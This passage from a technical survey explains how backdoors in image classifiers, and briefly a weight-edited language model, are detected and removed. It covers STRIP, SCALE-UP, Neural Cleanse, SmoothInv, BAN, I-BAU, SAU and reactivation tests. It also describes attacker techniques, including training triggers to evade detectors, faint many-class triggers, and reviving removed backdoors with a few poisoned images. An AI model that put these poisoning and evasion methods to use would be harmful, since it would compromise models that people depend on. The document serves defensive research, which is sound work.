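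This looks like the opposite of what Weng and colleagues found on the same dataset, where adversarial training raised attack success to 67.2%. The labels probably explain the difference. Manoj and Blum's attacker mislabels the poisoned images, which creates the contradiction. With clean-label poison, a stamped 7 is still labelled "7", so the network can learn both the digit and the patch without contradiction. Robust error then does not reveal the poisoning unless F contains the patch.

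The warning may also be hard to recognise on more difficult data. On MNIST, a developer who knows that the clean level is 9% would notice a rise to 13%. On CIFAR-10, the network that Zhao and Wressnegger trained adversarially on clean data already misclassified about 55% of attacked test images, so a few extra points of error from poison would be easy to miss.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is about as hard as filtering the poisoned examples out of the training set. A method for either task can be used to do the other, as long as the poisoned share is not too large. This gives some theoretical support to filtering before adversarial training, but it does not provide a way to build a good filter.

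### The loss of clean accuracy

Spatial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points, and composite training lowered it by 13. On CIFAR-100, composite training lowered it by almost 20 points, raising the error rate on ordinary images from 24% to 44%. Gao and colleagues recovered one or two points by mixing 90% worst-case changes with 10% random ones, and the backdoor stayed suppressed. With 60% worst-case changes, the defence stopped working in most cases.

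Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that some loss is unavoidable with a close relative of adversarial training. For a small L2 limit ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε ‖∇L(x)‖

where ∇L(x) is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the image changes. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on steep gradients. Granziol studies a penalty on the squared gradient, using kernel ridge regression, a simpler method that can stand in for a very wide neural network. In this model, increasing the penalty always reduces the network's effective capacity and always worsens its fit to the training data.

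This connects with Manoj and Blum's account of excess capacity, since the penalty leaves less room both to memorise a trigger and to learn rare or subtle features of real objects. The proof concerns fit to the training data, not accuracy on new images, but in Granziol's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a larger penalty always lowered test accuracy too. Random crops and flips did little against the backdoor on their own, but when they were combined with the penalty, the attacker needed much more poison. Training for five times as long improved the fit to the training data but also made the backdoor more effective.

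Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on whether the developer also needs to resist adversarial examples. A developer who already uses adversarial training for that purpose has accepted most of this loss, and Zhao and Wressnegger's filter then adds protection against patches while lowering average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a point. A developer who worries only about backdoors would give up accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against poisoned data that may not be present.

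## Detecting a backdoor by perturbing inputs and reconstructing triggers

Detecting which models and inputs are poisoned would let a defender avoid losing accuracy on all the clean ones. Detection uses many of the same perturbations as removal, but a perturbation only has to affect triggered inputs differently from clean ones, even if it doesn't disable the trigger.

### Blending and brightening single inputs

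*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input by blending it with other images to see whether the network's answer changes. In one example, the researchers trained a network to read any handwritten digit with a small square in the bottom right corner as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's answer varied with the digit they added. When the 8 carried the square, the answer was 7 every time. The trigger still works on a blended image because an attacker designs it to work on any image.

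STRIP makes N blended copies of an input and averages how unsure the network is about each one:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log₂ yₙₖ

Here yₙₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k for copy n. A low H suggests a trigger. Unlike Grosse and colleagues' measure for noisy copies, H does not depend on how often the label changes. If the network labelled one copy a 3 and the next a 5, both with high confidence, H would be close to 0, just as it is for a trigger. The test works because the network is usually somewhat uncertain about a mixture of two photographs, whereas a trigger makes it confident of one class. It therefore needs the network's probabilities, which some interfaces hide.

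The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, by choosing the value of H that 1% of them fall below, and then flag any input with a lower H. With this threshold and 100 copies per input, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in two CIFAR-10 experiments and one on traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of the digits with a square. On traffic signs, ten copies were enough, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds an ordinary prediction took.

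STRIP still worked against large triggers, but the gap in H between clean and triggered images was smaller. With a small patch on CIFAR-10, the lowest H among clean images was 0.029 and the highest among triggered images was below 0.00000001. With a faint Hello Kitty over the whole picture, these values were 0.0035 and 0.0024. A threshold between 0.0024 and 0.0035 still separates the test images perfectly, but a defender who has never seen the trigger would need luck to choose one.

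A trigger that works only on some classes is harder for STRIP to detect. Gao and colleagues planted one that turned seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on only 12% to 20% of ships and trucks. Blending a triggered cat image with a truck image weakens the cat's features as well as the trigger, and this backdoor depends on both. The researchers concluded that STRIP would probably miss such triggers unless the defender already had some triggered images for comparison.

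*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses brightness instead. Li and colleagues had found that darkening a grey trigger weakened it but brightening it made no difference. A defender doesn't know which pixels to brighten, so SCALE-UP brightens all of them. It makes five copies of the image, multiplies their pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 respectively, caps the results at 1, and counts how many copies keep the original label. At a factor of 11, every value above 0.09 becomes 1, so most of a photograph washes out while a black-and-white patch stays unchanged. The test needs only the network's predicted labels, and it slowed prediction by only about 5% because the network can process the copies together.

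This account is less convincing for a trigger spread over the whole image. Guo and colleagues offer a proof for a simplified model (kernel regression), but it assumes that poisoned images become as numerous as clean ones, whereas real attacks often poison 1% of the training data or less. The experiments are better evidence, since the test still worked on a patch backdoor with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, at least for the triggered images that fooled the network.

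The next table gives detection scores on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SCALE-UP used 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose labels are naturally stable. ShrinkPad is used here as a detector, presumably by flagging images whose label changes after shrinking and padding.

| Attack | STRIP | ShrinkPad | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
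| Label-consistent (patch) | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Transformation-resistant patch | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.970 |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.830 |
| WaNet (warp) | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.925 |
| ISSBA (varies by image) | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.945 |

STRIP and SCALE-UP work only if the trigger survives a perturbation, whereas flipping, shrinking or repainting an image helps only if the trigger does not survive. This makes it hard for an attacker to evade both kinds of defense. Training a patch to withstand random shifts gets it past ShrinkPad but leaves it fully exposed to STRIP. A universal adversarial perturbation is more fragile, and ShrinkPad does better than STRIP against it. However, WaNet and ISSBA evaded both.

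Guo and colleagues also tested SCALE-UP against an attacker who knows about it and trains the network to give brightened triggered images their true labels. The detection score fell to 0.467, making the test useless. But this training also made the trigger so fragile that random noise, which barely affected the ordinary backdoor, greatly reduced its success. An attacker might train against both brightening and noise, which the experiment did not cover.

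### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Blending and brightening can catch a backdoor only when someone uses it, but a defender who has the model file can search for the trigger before deploying the model. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut. Getting a network to classify pictures of every other class as "bird" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but if the network has a "bird" backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The defender therefore looks for a class that requires a suspiciously small change.

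For each class c, the search looks for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(f((1 − m)xᵢ + mt), c) + λ|m|

The inner expression is the formula for a patch trigger, except that the defender knows neither m nor t. The loss ℓ is small when the network assigns the stamped images to class c. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term favours a small trigger. Mask values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so an ordinary gradient search can adjust them. The researchers tuned λ during the search so that the trigger moved more than 99% of the clean images to class c.

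This gives one mask size per class, and an outlier test then looks for a size that is abnormally small. The anomaly index of a class is

|its mask size − the median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance from the median, which a single extreme value hardly affects. Suppose nine clean classes need masks of 70, 75, 80 and so on up to 110 pixels, and "bird" needs 12. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so "bird" has an index of 75.5/(1.4826 × 12.5), or about 4.1. No other class exceeds 1.3. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

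They tried this on six backdoored networks for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying which class the attacker had chosen. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. It is also slow with so many classes. A full search took 5.2 hours, though stopping early on unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours.

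To repair a network with the reconstructed trigger, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the training images, stamped the trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network for one pass. For PubFig, a small dataset, they used all the training images. They compared this with fine-tuning on clean images alone. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original trigger.

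| Network | Before repair (%) | Fine-tuned with reconstructed trigger (%) | Fine-tuned on clean images only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| PubFig faces | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Trojan Square faces | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Trojan Watermark faces | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. The first four rows show why reconstructing the trigger matters. Clean images never activate the backdoor, so retraining on them does little to remove it. The last two networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite a few chosen neurons, and slight retraining was enough to disrupt the trigger's effect on them. Later methods fine-tune against worst-case changes without first reconstructing a trigger.

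Neural Cleanse has several known weaknesses, most of which follow from the outlier test:

- **Large triggers.** On 32×32 traffic signs, squares larger than 14×14 needed masks as big as those of clean classes. The limit was higher for networks with many classes, reaching 39% of the image for YouTube faces.
- **Many target classes.** Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had their own backdoors, a small mask no longer stood out. The search still recovered the triggers, so a suspicious defender could inspect them by eye or repair every class.
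- **Several triggers for one class.** A single run found only one of nine squares. Three rounds of search and repair brought all nine below 5%.
- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** The defender has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes.

The formula can represent a blended trigger, but a blend at 10% strength over a CIFAR-10 image has a mask size of about 102, compared with 9 for the 3×3 patch. A warp that moves pixels, such as WaNet's, does not fit the formula.

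### Triggers that other people can use

The reconstructed triggers often differed from the attacker's. In the four networks with ordinary patch backdoors, they appeared in the same corner as the originals but were somewhat smaller. In the two Trojan networks, they appeared in a different place and covered less than a sixth of the original area, yet worked at least as well. When Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to remove from the Trojan Square network, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

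In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked whether an outsider could exploit this if they had the trained network and some test images but didn't know the trigger or the training data.

Ordinary adversarial examples don't help much in detecting a backdoor, because they tend to look like random noise even when the network has one. An ordinary network responds to so many faint patterns that the search can succeed without finding the trigger. Adversarial examples for a robust network require much larger perturbations, and they show recognisable features of the class the network mistakes them for. In a poisoned network, the trigger is one of the features of the target class.

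Sun and colleagues therefore needed a robust version of a network they had not trained. They used denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy of the input with a denoising network before the classifier labels it, so the classifier needs no retraining. They set the noise to σ = 1 and then searched for changes with an L2 size of 20 or 60. The changes had to be on the scale of the trigger, and a 30×30 colour patch can have an L2 size of up to 52. The robustness certificate does not cover changes this large, since even if 99% of the noisy copies received the same label, the certified radius would be only 2.3.

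On the poisoned networks, these altered images contained dense spots of colour, usually colours from the attacker's patch. Clean networks produced far fewer. A person then picked out the suspicious regions, from which the researchers derived substitute triggers. The table compares these with the original trigger on networks that distinguish two or five ImageNet classes. The last column is a control that used random pieces of the same altered images.

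| Attack | Classes | Original trigger (%) | Substitute trigger (%) | Random pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 20.4 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6 | 89.2 | 11.0 |
| Hidden-trigger | 2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 14.9 |
| Hidden-trigger | 5 | 74.6 | 82.3 | 14.3 |
| Label-consistent | 2 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 8.2 |
| Label-consistent | 5 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 18.0 |

The substitutes beat the original trigger in every row, but the comparison somewhat favors them. For at least the five-class BadNets network, the table gives the best of several substitutes, while the attacker had only one trigger. The tests also used few images, 50 for the two-class networks and 200 for the others. Still, the gap between the substitutes and the random pieces is too large to be explained by either the selection of the best substitute or the small number of images.

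An adversarial patch can also fool a clean network, so the substitutes might have had nothing to do with the backdoor. Sun and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure on clean networks. On ImageNet, the resulting patches caused few errors. The control was weaker for two clean networks from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned classifiers for testing detectors. These networks classified more than half of the patched images correctly, but could have misclassified nearly half. On poisoned TrojAI networks, the substitutes' average success rate ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on the complexity of the attacks in each part of the collection.

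Another doubt is that the method relies on human judgement, and the researchers already knew what a trigger looks like. They recruited 15 people with a computer science background who were not familiar with backdoors, and asked each to classify 50 TrojAI networks as clean or poisoned. The five who used denoised smoothing were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for the five who saw saliency maps. Patches made by the first group succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% on clean ones, which is a better control than the two TrojAI examples. But the groups were very small, and the networks came from the easiest part of the collection.

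These results undermine the common assumption that only someone who knows the trigger can use a backdoor. Chen and colleagues wanted their face-recognition backdoor to respond only to one pair of glasses, but training does not enforce such precision. The network learns some rule that the attacker's patch satisfies, and other patches satisfy it too, including some that look nothing like the original. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model may therefore be giving control of it to anyone who downloads it. This also helps defenders, who need to find only one working trigger to know that something is wrong.

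The title of Sun and colleagues' paper is broader than their experiments support. They tested only patches, and they say their method does not apply directly to blends, warps, reflections or photo filters. An outsider also needs the model file to compute gradients. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

### Working from a single image

People cannot screen thousands of models by inspecting images by hand. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, automated the search with a method called SmoothInv. It starts from one clean image, averages the network's predicted probabilities over 40 noisy copies, and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the probability of a suspected target class. The total change has an L2 norm of at most 5 or 10. SmoothInv needs no mask or penalty on mask area because the smoothing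 alone steers the search towards the trigger.

They tested four backdoored networks and measured how often each reconstructed trigger worked on other images.

| Trigger | Original (%) | Neural Cleanse, one image (%) | Same search without smoothing (%) | SmoothInv with denoiser (%) | SmoothInv without denoiser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon (TrojAI) | 100 | 12.2 | 36.0 | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| 30×30 square | 54.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
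| Nine pixels | 99.3 | 0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| One pixel | 79.7 | 0 | 84.9 | 93.9 | 99.5 |

Neural Cleanse does badly here partly because it was built to use many images. SmoothInv also had an advantage because the researchers tried eight combinations of noise and size for each image and kept the best. The one-pixel trigger has an L2 size of about 1, so a reconstruction of size 5 could change the image much more than the attacker did. The most informative comparison is with the same search without smoothing. Smoothing helps a lot with the polygon and the square but only modestly with the two tiny triggers.

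SmoothInv worked better without the denoiser, although Sun and colleagues had seen no obvious pattern when they left it out. A denoiser protects the photograph but can also remove part of the trigger. Without the denoiser, the nine-pixel trigger still worked 94.9% of the time at σ = 0.25. Randomised smoothing fails as a defence because noise damages the photograph before it damages the trigger, and SmoothInv uses this same effect to reconstruct the trigger.

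The defender does not know the target class, so SmoothInv tries every class and checks whether the resulting change also fools the network on other images. In all four networks, this happened only for the attacker's class. Four networks are too few to estimate how often the test gives a false alarm.

Sun and Kolter then tried to defeat their own method, SmoothInv. The version with a denoiser missed a trigger made of Gaussian noise, but the version without one still recovered triggers that worked 65% to 91% of the time, depending on the size allowed. They also trained networks to classify noisy triggered images correctly. As with SCALE-UP, evading detection this way weakened the backdoor. The success rate of the nine-pixel trigger fell from 99.3% to 92.6% and that of the single-pixel trigger from 79.7% to 45.8%, and SmoothInv still recovered a trigger from the nine-pixel network that worked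 88.8% of the time. SmoothInv does not work on warps or photo filters, probably because a small L2 change to one image describes them poorly.

### Perturbing the weights

A search that never describes the trigger avoids this limitation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, leave the image alone and perturb the network. They multiply each neuron's weights w by a factor slightly above or below 1:

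w′ = (1 + δ)w

The same applies to the biases. A worst-case search, like the one in adversarial training, finds the factors within a small limit that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, the misclassified images tend to be assigned to the target class, rather than spread over the classes as in a clean network, because perturbing the neurons that recognise the trigger is the easiest way to cause errors. Niu and colleagues saw the same concentration when they perturbed images.

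The result varied from one search to the next, so BAN adds a second step. It looks for a small set of internal features that is enough to classify clean images correctly, then switches those features off. This has little effect on how a perturbed clean network behaves, but a perturbed backdoored network then relies on the features the trigger uses and sends even more images to the target class.

Xu and colleagues trained 20 networks for each attack on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many ResNet-18 networks each method flagged. BTI-DBF, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, also separates ordinary features from backdoor features. Its column shows results for a version that Xu and colleagues improved.

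| Networks (20 of each) | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets (patch) | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended (whole image) | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet (warp) | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| InputAware (varies by image) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bpp (reduced colour depth) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Across three network designs, BAN classified 97.2% of networks correctly, the improved BTI-DBF 86.4% and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. Neural Cleanse found every blended backdoor in the table, perhaps because a small part of the pattern was enough to activate the backdoor. It found none of the InputAware backdoors, which have no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

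The original BTI-DBF improved on difficult attacks but got worse on easy ones. It detected 19 of the 20 networks backdoored with InputAware and all those backdoored with Bpp, but only 5 with a plain patch and none with a blend. Its search for ordinary features did not penalize their number, so it tended to count nearly all features as ordinary, including the backdoor's. Xu and colleagues fixed this by adding the penalty. They also found that patches have a weaker effect on a network's internal features than warps do, so a detector tuned to strong effects can miss patches, the oldest attack in the field.

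BAN does not have to try every class, which saves time when there are many. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it took 19 minutes, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF. The same perturbation also helps remove backdoors. Fine-tuning the ResNet-18 networks to stay correct while their weights were perturbed reduced average attack success from 99.3% to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. BAN also detected two existing attacks designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. Neither attack targets BAN's weight perturbation, so this is a weaker test against an informed attacker than those used for SCALE-UP and SmoothInv.

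### Detection against recent attacks

Most of these detectors look for an anomaly, such as one class that is unusually easy to reach or one input whose prediction is unusually stable. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, describe an attack in which neither is likely to stand out. They planted 1,000 faint whole-image triggers in a single ImageNet network, one for every class, and designed triggers for similar classes to reinforce one another. The average success rate was 72.0% with two poisoned images per class (0.16% of the training data), 85.8% with five, and 93.8% with eight. The attack did not change clean accuracy.

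They ran five detectors. STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC check single inputs. IBD-PSC does this by rescaling the network's parameters and testing whether the prediction persists. BARBIE and MM-BD check the whole model. BARBIE counts violations of what is expected of clean models and flags a model at five violations. MM-BD flags a model when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Detector | 0.16% poison | 0.39% poison | 0.62% poison |
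|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP (score) | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SCALE-UP (score) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| IBD-PSC (score) | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| BARBIE (violations) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| MM-BD (p-value) | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.129 |

Neither model-level test flagged any network. Of the tests on single inputs, only IBD-PSC did better than guessing, and only at the two higher poison rates. BARBIE came close to flagging the network at 0.62%. A stricter limit would have caught that network, but Lin and colleagues had too few clean models to tell how many of them such a limit would also flag.

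Random guessing scores about 0.5, so STRIP's 0.31 means that triggered images were usually less stable than clean ones. Flagging unusually unstable inputs instead would have scored 0.69, but a defender without triggered examples could not know which kind to flag. The low score also suggests that blending destroys these faint triggers. If so, shrinking or repainting the image might work well against them, but Lin and colleagues did not test that.

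They also did not test Neural Cleanse, SmoothInv or BAN. Neural Cleanse would probably struggle, since it failed when a fifth of the traffic signs had backdoors, and here every class has one. SmoothInv was built for patches. BAN might have a similar problem to Neural Cleanse if the errors it causes spread over 1,000 target classes instead of concentrating in one.

Detection has worked better against another attack from 2026, which directly edits the weights of a finished language model. The detector by Zeng and colleagues caught most edited models but also raised some false alarms. Such an abrupt change to a few neurons may be easier to find in the weights than a backdoor that the network learned gradually along with everything else.

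## Adversarial unlearning of a backdoor after training

Someone who downloads a trained image classifier cannot change how it was trained. They may have a few thousand clean images, but they don't know what the trigger looks like. Fine-tuning on the clean images alone usually does little to remove the backdoor, as the Neural Cleanse experiments showed. Adversarial unlearning instead fine-tunes the model on worst-case perturbations that stand in for the unknown trigger. It often reduces attack success to a few per cent, but in many cases a handful of poisoned images is enough to restore the backdoor.

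### Searching for one perturbation that affects every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced a method called I-BAU, which solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

As in adversarial training, an inner search finds the worst perturbation and an outer step adjusts the weights θ to withstand it. Here, though, all n clean images share a single perturbation δ, just as an attacker adds the same trigger to every image. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target class, because the search only pushes predictions away from the correct label. Neural Cleanse also searches for a perturbation and repairs the network, but it finishes the search before starting the repair.

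The obvious approach to this problem, alternating between the two steps with an existing method for finding universal adversarial perturbations, gave erratic results over 20 runs. The existing method adds up perturbations made for individual images, and these can cancel out. The outer step also treats δ as fixed, which is justified only if the inner search has found the true worst case, but in practice the search stops early.

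I-BAU corrects for this by estimating how the pattern would change if the weights changed. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss in the formula, and δ(θ) the pattern that the search returns for weights θ. The full gradient is then

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

The second term is zero if δ is at a peak of the loss, but not if the search stopped on the way up. The implicit function theorem gives an estimate of the unknown factor:

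dδ/dθ ≈ −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let H = θδ − δ²/2. The worst case is δ = θ, where the loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. Suppose the search stops halfway, at δ = θ/2. The first term, ∂H/∂θ, is then θ/2, only half the correct gradient. The second term is the product of dδ/dθ, estimated as 1, and ∂H/∂δ, which is θ/2. Adding it gives θ, the correct gradient.

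The correction is exact here because H is quadratic. For a CIFAR-10 network, the matrix to invert has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so I-BAU approximates the result with a few rounds of an iterative solver. The proof that the method converges assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

### I-BAU and its rivals

Other repairs also need only the model and some clean images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since they may serve only the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses a less poisoned version of the model as a teacher and trains the original to imitate the teacher's internal responses. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the weights and removes the neurons most sensitive to the perturbation.

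Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave each defence 5,000 clean images. The table shows attack success. The "smooth" trigger is a faint pattern without sharp edges, and the "all-to-all" trigger makes the model label images from each class as the next class.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Neural Cleanse (%) | Fine-pruning (%) | NAD (%) | I-BAU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
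| BadNets (patch) | 98.3 | 8.8 | 96.7 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Blended cartoon | 99.8 | 34.0 | 89.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Smooth | 99.2 | 46.9 | 9.4 | 54.4 | 18.3 |
| Trojan Watermark | 100 | 6.0 | 99.9 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| All-to-all | 85.0 | 82.9 | 66.5 | 2.3 | 10.5 |

The researchers treat an attack success rate of about 10% as the floor for single-target attacks, because random guessing would produce the target label that often. I-BAU was not always the best method, but it had no outright failures. It kept clean accuracy between 80% and 84% across eight attacks, compared with about 85% before the repair, while NAD's clean accuracy ranged from 43% to 79%. However, the researchers reported I-BAU's CIFAR-10 results at the point where its clean accuracy had fallen to the level of the most effective rival for that attack, and a real defender would not have that reference point.

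The results on German traffic signs did not depend on this choice. After 100 rounds, I-BAU had reduced the success rate of all eight attacks to about 5% or less, with clean accuracy of at least 97.7%. NAD's clean accuracy fell below 50% for every attack, partly because its standard preprocessing flips images, which can change what a traffic sign means.

I-BAU also needed little data and time. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the success rate of the Trojan Watermark attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 4%, although clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse had no effect with so few images. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring the success rate of single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for fine-pruning and more than six minutes for Neural Cleanse.

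### Perturbations that fool both models

A single shared pattern poorly approximates a trigger that varies from image to image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore returned to a separate perturbation for each image, but used only some of these perturbations.

Their method, SAU, compares the original backdoored model with the copy being repaired. If a trigger still works on the copy, both models give a triggered image the same wrong label. An adversarial example that fools only the copy, or that the two models mislabel differently, cannot be a working trigger. Training against such examples lowers accuracy on clean images without helping to remove the backdoor.

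SAU's inner search looks for perturbations that raise the error of both models while keeping their outputs similar. The outer step trains the copy on clean images and adds a penalty for agreeing with the original model's mistakes:

−log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the copy assigns to the original model's wrong label. The penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. The copy can therefore reduce the penalty by predicting either the correct label or a different wrong one.

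Wei and colleagues prove that if the trigger lies within the perturbation set, the fraction of images on which it works can't exceed the fraction with a harmful perturbation of this shared kind. They tested SAU on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned and 2,500 clean images for the repair. The table shows attack success for five of the attacks they tested.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Fine-pruning (%) | NAD (%) | ANP (%) | I-BAU (%) | SAU (%) |
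|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 95.0 | 57.1 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Blended (whole image) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 84.9 | 14.0 | 6.1 |
| InputAware (varies by image) | 98.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| LF (smooth pattern) | 99.3 | 99.0 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| SIG (clean-label wave) | 98.3 | 26.2 | 10.7 | 36.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The InputAware row shows the benefit of dropping the shared pattern. SAU was less successful at restoring correct labels. After the repair, the blended trigger produced the attacker's label 6.1% of the time, but the model classified only 64.9% of triggered images correctly.

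On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the patch still succeeded 98.3% of the time after I-BAU but only 0.5% after SAU. A further test on this dataset showed that SAU's inner search mattered most. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary adversarial search, the blended attack's success rose from almost zero to 69%. Replacing only the outer step left the backdoor suppressed but lowered clean accuracy from 51% to 38%.

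SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Its search could change each pixel value by up to 0.2. WaNet's largest change to a pixel value in each image averaged 0.17 on CIFAR-10 but 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet, beyond the limit. These results fit the proof, but SAU's success against patches does not, since a white patch can change a pixel value by almost 1. The search probably finds other patterns that activate the same backdoor, much as Sun and colleagues found substitute triggers.

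Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid searching for an image perturbation. They work with the network's last hidden layer, where a trigger tends to shift the internal values in a consistent direction, as Ahlers and colleagues also found. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that moves every clean image into that class:

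minimise ½‖s‖² such that (wₖ − wⱼ) · (s + zᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here zᵢ is the hidden-layer representation of image i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final-layer weights for the two classes. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the exact minimum. An unusually small shift indicates the likely target class. The defender then fine-tunes the model to keep the correct labels when that shift is added. Iwahana and colleagues report that this removes backdoors better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet.

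### Testing whether the backdoor is gone

Low attack success shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by trying to reactivate seemingly removed backdoors with slight retraining or an adjusted trigger.

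Their retuning test fine-tunes a repaired model for a few passes on a small set of images, all clean except for one to ten poisoned ones. They ran the same test on a model that had never had a backdoor. To show what is possible, they also included an ideal repair that a real defender could not carry out, which fine-tunes the backdoored model on correctly labeled images that carry the attacker's real trigger.

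The table shows attack success before and after retuning on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training images poisoned. FT-SAM and FST both fine-tune the model on clean images. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and then trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | BadNets (%) | Blended (%) | SSBA (%) | Label-consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
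| Ideal repair | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

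Attack success rose back above 80% in 16 of the 20 cases with the five existing repairs, while it never exceeded 8.1% for the model without a backdoor. This is strong evidence that the repaired models had kept something that made the trigger easy to relearn. The last row shows PAM, a new repair the researchers designed in response.

Their second test leaves the repaired model's weights unchanged and trains a small network to add a faint perturbation to triggered images, so that the repaired model responds to them as its retuned version would. On CIFAR-10, this raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. The perturbations had little effect on images without the trigger or on a model that had never had a backdoor.

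The first version of the attack fooled clean models too, as ordinary adversarial examples would. The researchers then added a training term that penalised success against the ideally repaired model, so the result for the clean model is less independent than it looks. The test on ordinary images is better evidence that the perturbations work together with the trigger.

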